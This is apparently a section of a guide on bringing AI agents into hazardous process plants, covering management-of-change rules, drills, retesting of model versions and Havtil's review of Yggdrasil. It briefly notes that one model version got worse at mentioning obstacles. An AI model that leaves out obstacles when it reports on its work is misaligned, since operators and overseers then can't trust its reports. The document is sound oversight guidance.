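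A plant also needs enough operators to run without the agent. OSHA's *Management of Organizational Change* (2009), a memorandum from the US workplace-safety regulator, explains how the rule on managing changes applies to changes in organisation and staffing that could affect a hazardous process. If a plant goes from three console operators to two because an agent handles routine work, its review should establish who will do that work when the agent is off at night, since calling in a third operator may take an hour.

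### Drills with the agent absent, and with it wrong

The US rule requires refresher training at least every three years, and more often if necessary. Employers must consult operators about how often. Three years seems too long between refreshers for software that changes quickly. A supplier that replaced its language model every four months would release nine versions in that time.

It also seems inadequate for maintaining manual skill. The reduction in manual interventions that Engineer Live reports at Fadhili is a benefit, but it also gives operators less practice. The rule's non-mandatory appendix suggests a remedy that predates language models, in which operators at a simulated control panel are shown an upset and bring the process back to normal. A plant with an agent could run some of these sessions with the agent off. It could also schedule a few hours of live running without the agent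 each quarter, when the process is steady.

Other drills should include an agent that gives wrong advice. Brian Neve's *Artificial Intelligence in Process Control* describes a useful case at an unnamed plant. An AI suggested replacing a thermocouple (a temperature sensor) on a furnace, but the real cause was a sticky fuel valve. The plant restarted with the fault still there, and a furnace fire followed.

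In a drill based on that case, the simulated agent would attribute the problem to the thermocouple. To pass, the crew would have to compare its reading with a second thermocouple's before restarting, then move the fuel valve from 40% to 50% from the console while someone outside watched whether the stem moved. This fits CISA's advice on checking AI output, which also mentions vibration sensors and voltage readings. CISA adds that staff should know what to do if the output is invalid.

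ExxonMobil already uses adaptive AI functions to optimise production at 100 wells, but it has said little about its own retraining. Dylan Pugh said that "we may also need training for behavioral or organizational changes" if greater autonomy is to succeed, according to Control Global. He was describing a possible need rather than an actual programme.

### When a new model counts as a change

Management of change is the formal review a plant requires before it alters equipment, software or procedures. Under the US rule, the plant must first consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long the change will last, and who has to authorise it. It must also inform and train the people affected before starting up the changed part of the process.

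The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning a replacement that satisfies the design specification, for example an identical pump. OSHA (2006) confirms that such a replacement needs no review.

Whether a new version of a language model could qualify for the exemption depends on the specification. If the specification requires only that the agent answer operators' questions about the unit, almost any model satisfies it, and almost every model change would be exempt. If it instead requires the agent to pick the right tag in at least 995 of 1,000 test requests and report every failed data query, the plant has to test the new version before it can claim the exemption.

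The appendix to the rule suggests that a change of language model should be reviewed, since it lists "computer program revisions" and changes to alarms and interlocks among changes to equipment. The appendix doesn't bind employers, and its drafters had ordinary programs in mind, where an engineer can compare the old lines with the new. An engineer can't compare language models this way, and any answer may have changed in the new one. GPT-6.2, for instance, got worse at mentioning obstacles.

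The following table extends the rule and its appendix to agents by inference. No regulator has issued it.

| Change | Review before use? | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New language model or version | Yes | The whole test set |
| New wording in the standing instructions | Yes, by checklist if minor | The whole test set, because one sentence can affect any answer |
| New tool, wider limits or write access | Yes, with a hazard study | The whole test set, plus simulator trials |
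| Revised procedure or drawing | As part of the review of the procedure or equipment | Questions on that subject, including whether the old version still turns up |
| "Ignore that thermometer tonight", typed in the chat | Yes, as a temporary change | The effect on any open task |
| New readings and shift-log entries | No | Nothing specific; routine monitoring continues |

The thermometer instruction can have the same effect as bypassing an instrument, even though it looks harmless. The appendix warns that temporary changes have caused several catastrophes and tend to become permanent, and it calls for time limits. An agent could easily enforce a time limit if its designers made such instructions expire at the end of the shift.

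Retesting also has to allow for chance. If a new model misreads "bring the column back to normal" one time in ten, a single trial will miss the problem 90% of the time. Twenty trials have about an 88% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.9²⁰), and 29 trials raise that to 95%. A plant could run 29 trials for each of its 50 most consequential requests. At half a minute each, those 1,450 trials would take about 12 hours of computer time. Checking the answers by hand would take far longer, so the plant would want requests with answers that a program can check, such as a tag and a value.

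CISA recommends testing AI on separate equipment first and then on realistic systems outside production, including real control hardware, before any trial in the live plant. It also recommends continually refining models with new plant data. Doing both is hard because weekly updates would require 52 rounds of testing a year. It would be more manageable to group updates into two or three releases a year and have a faster route for security fixes.

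These procedures don't work if the supplier changes the model without telling anyone. The contract should therefore fix the version and require notice of a new one. Running a short test set every morning would give some protection against unannounced changes.

Documentation also needs some adjustment. OSHA (1992) expected employers to include loop diagrams, flow charts and written descriptions of control and interlock systems in their safety information. The appendix adds that operating instructions need to describe the software's logic, which may not be apparent to the operator. Nobody can draw a useful flow chart of a language model, but an engineer can still document what surrounds it: the tags it may write to, the fixed checks, the data it reads, the conditions that switch it off and its latest test results.

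### Yggdrasil's 1,800 sequences

Yggdrasil shows how hard this kind of review is even without a language model. Automated sequences, some triggered by a single button, will help start up the process and the wells. Havtil counted about 1,800, mostly for well operations. Each follows fixed logic, so engineers can test it in a way they can't test an agent's answers. Siemens Energy says operators can use its simulation to validate procedures before applying them offshore, and Havtil agrees that the simulator helps find errors early.

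Havtil nevertheless found that Aker BP had no criteria for developing, testing and using the one-button sequences. Staff explained some principles orally, for instance that a sequence should be short, understandable and able to return the plant to a safe state. The company had also not assessed whether its new digital systems counted as new technology or as known technology in a new use, which is the Norwegian equivalent of asking whether something is a change. It had tested single sequences in the simulator, but not how operators cope when several run in parallel.

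Eventually two operators will monitor and run the field and handle any emergencies. A 2025 workload analysis found that this arrangement could be mentally demanding and could give them conflicting tasks. The analysis assumed that the new digital tools would work as intended, so it provides little evidence about the workload when they don't. Havtil also found that safety representatives had not taken part, in that role, in assessing how the new systems together would affect the operators.

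These findings concern automated sequences, not conversational agents, in a project still under construction. Havtil gave Aker BP until 31 August 2026 to say how it would respond. An agent that can start sequences would add to the same untested problem, since it could propose combinations that no engineer had listed. In a 2025 interview, *Weak risk management of AI in high hazard industry*, Havtil said that its existing requirements for managing risks and safety barriers also apply to AI, and that it had found examples of weak practice.

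### Do the extra steps cancel the time saved?

The eight-step procedure might take four minutes of the operator's attention, while typing 77 into the DCS takes ten seconds. The agent makes the job slower for an operator who already knows the tag and the value, and refining the procedure won't change that.

It is best not to use the agent for changes where the procedure takes longer than the agent saves. Suppose an operator makes ten changes in a shift, and the procedure adds four minutes to each change made with the agent. The agent saves 25 minutes on each of two difficult changes by finding out what is wrong, and one minute on each of the other eight. Using it for all ten saves 58 minutes and adds 40, for a net gain of 18 minutes. Using it only for the two difficult changes raises the net gain to 42 minutes, because it saves 50 and adds 8. These figures are invented, but a plant could measure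 its own from the log.

The value may also come from something other than saving the operator's time, such as lower steam use. At Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium, the chemical company Evonik Oxeno uses AI models that recommend efficient operating points on a dashboard, and operators make the final decision. Evonik reported in November 2026 that steam use per unit of product fell by about 6% in the first applications. On a hypothetical column that uses 20 tonnes of steam an hour at €30 a tonne, a 6% saving is worth €432 per 12-hour shift. Forty minutes of checking, at €60 an hour, costs €40. Evonik's figure is self-reported and its models do not converse, but the comparison shows why a plant might accept slower changes if they are better.

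The reply is weaker in two situations. During an upset, four minutes of an operator's attention can be worth far more than four minutes' wages, so operators should be free to stop using the agent and work directly from the DCS. When the agent adds little, as Dow found with AVA, extra checking makes it even less worthwhile.

Reviews also take time. The appendix to the US rule allows a checklist and one authorised reviewer for a minor, well-understood change. This would suit a corrected typing error in the agent's instructions. Shah (2026), in *5 AI Trends Defining the Future of Process Safety*, also recommends treating an AI deployment as a change, but says people reviewing an agent's output need manageable workloads. That is a reason to start with one unit and a short list of permitted requests.

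A plant can shorten the procedure once it has evidence. If the dial thermometer has agreed with the screen after each of the last 1,000 changes, the true rate of disagreement is probably below 0.3%, and the crew might check one change in ten instead of every one. If the US rule covers the process, dropping the step changes an operating procedure and so needs a review first.
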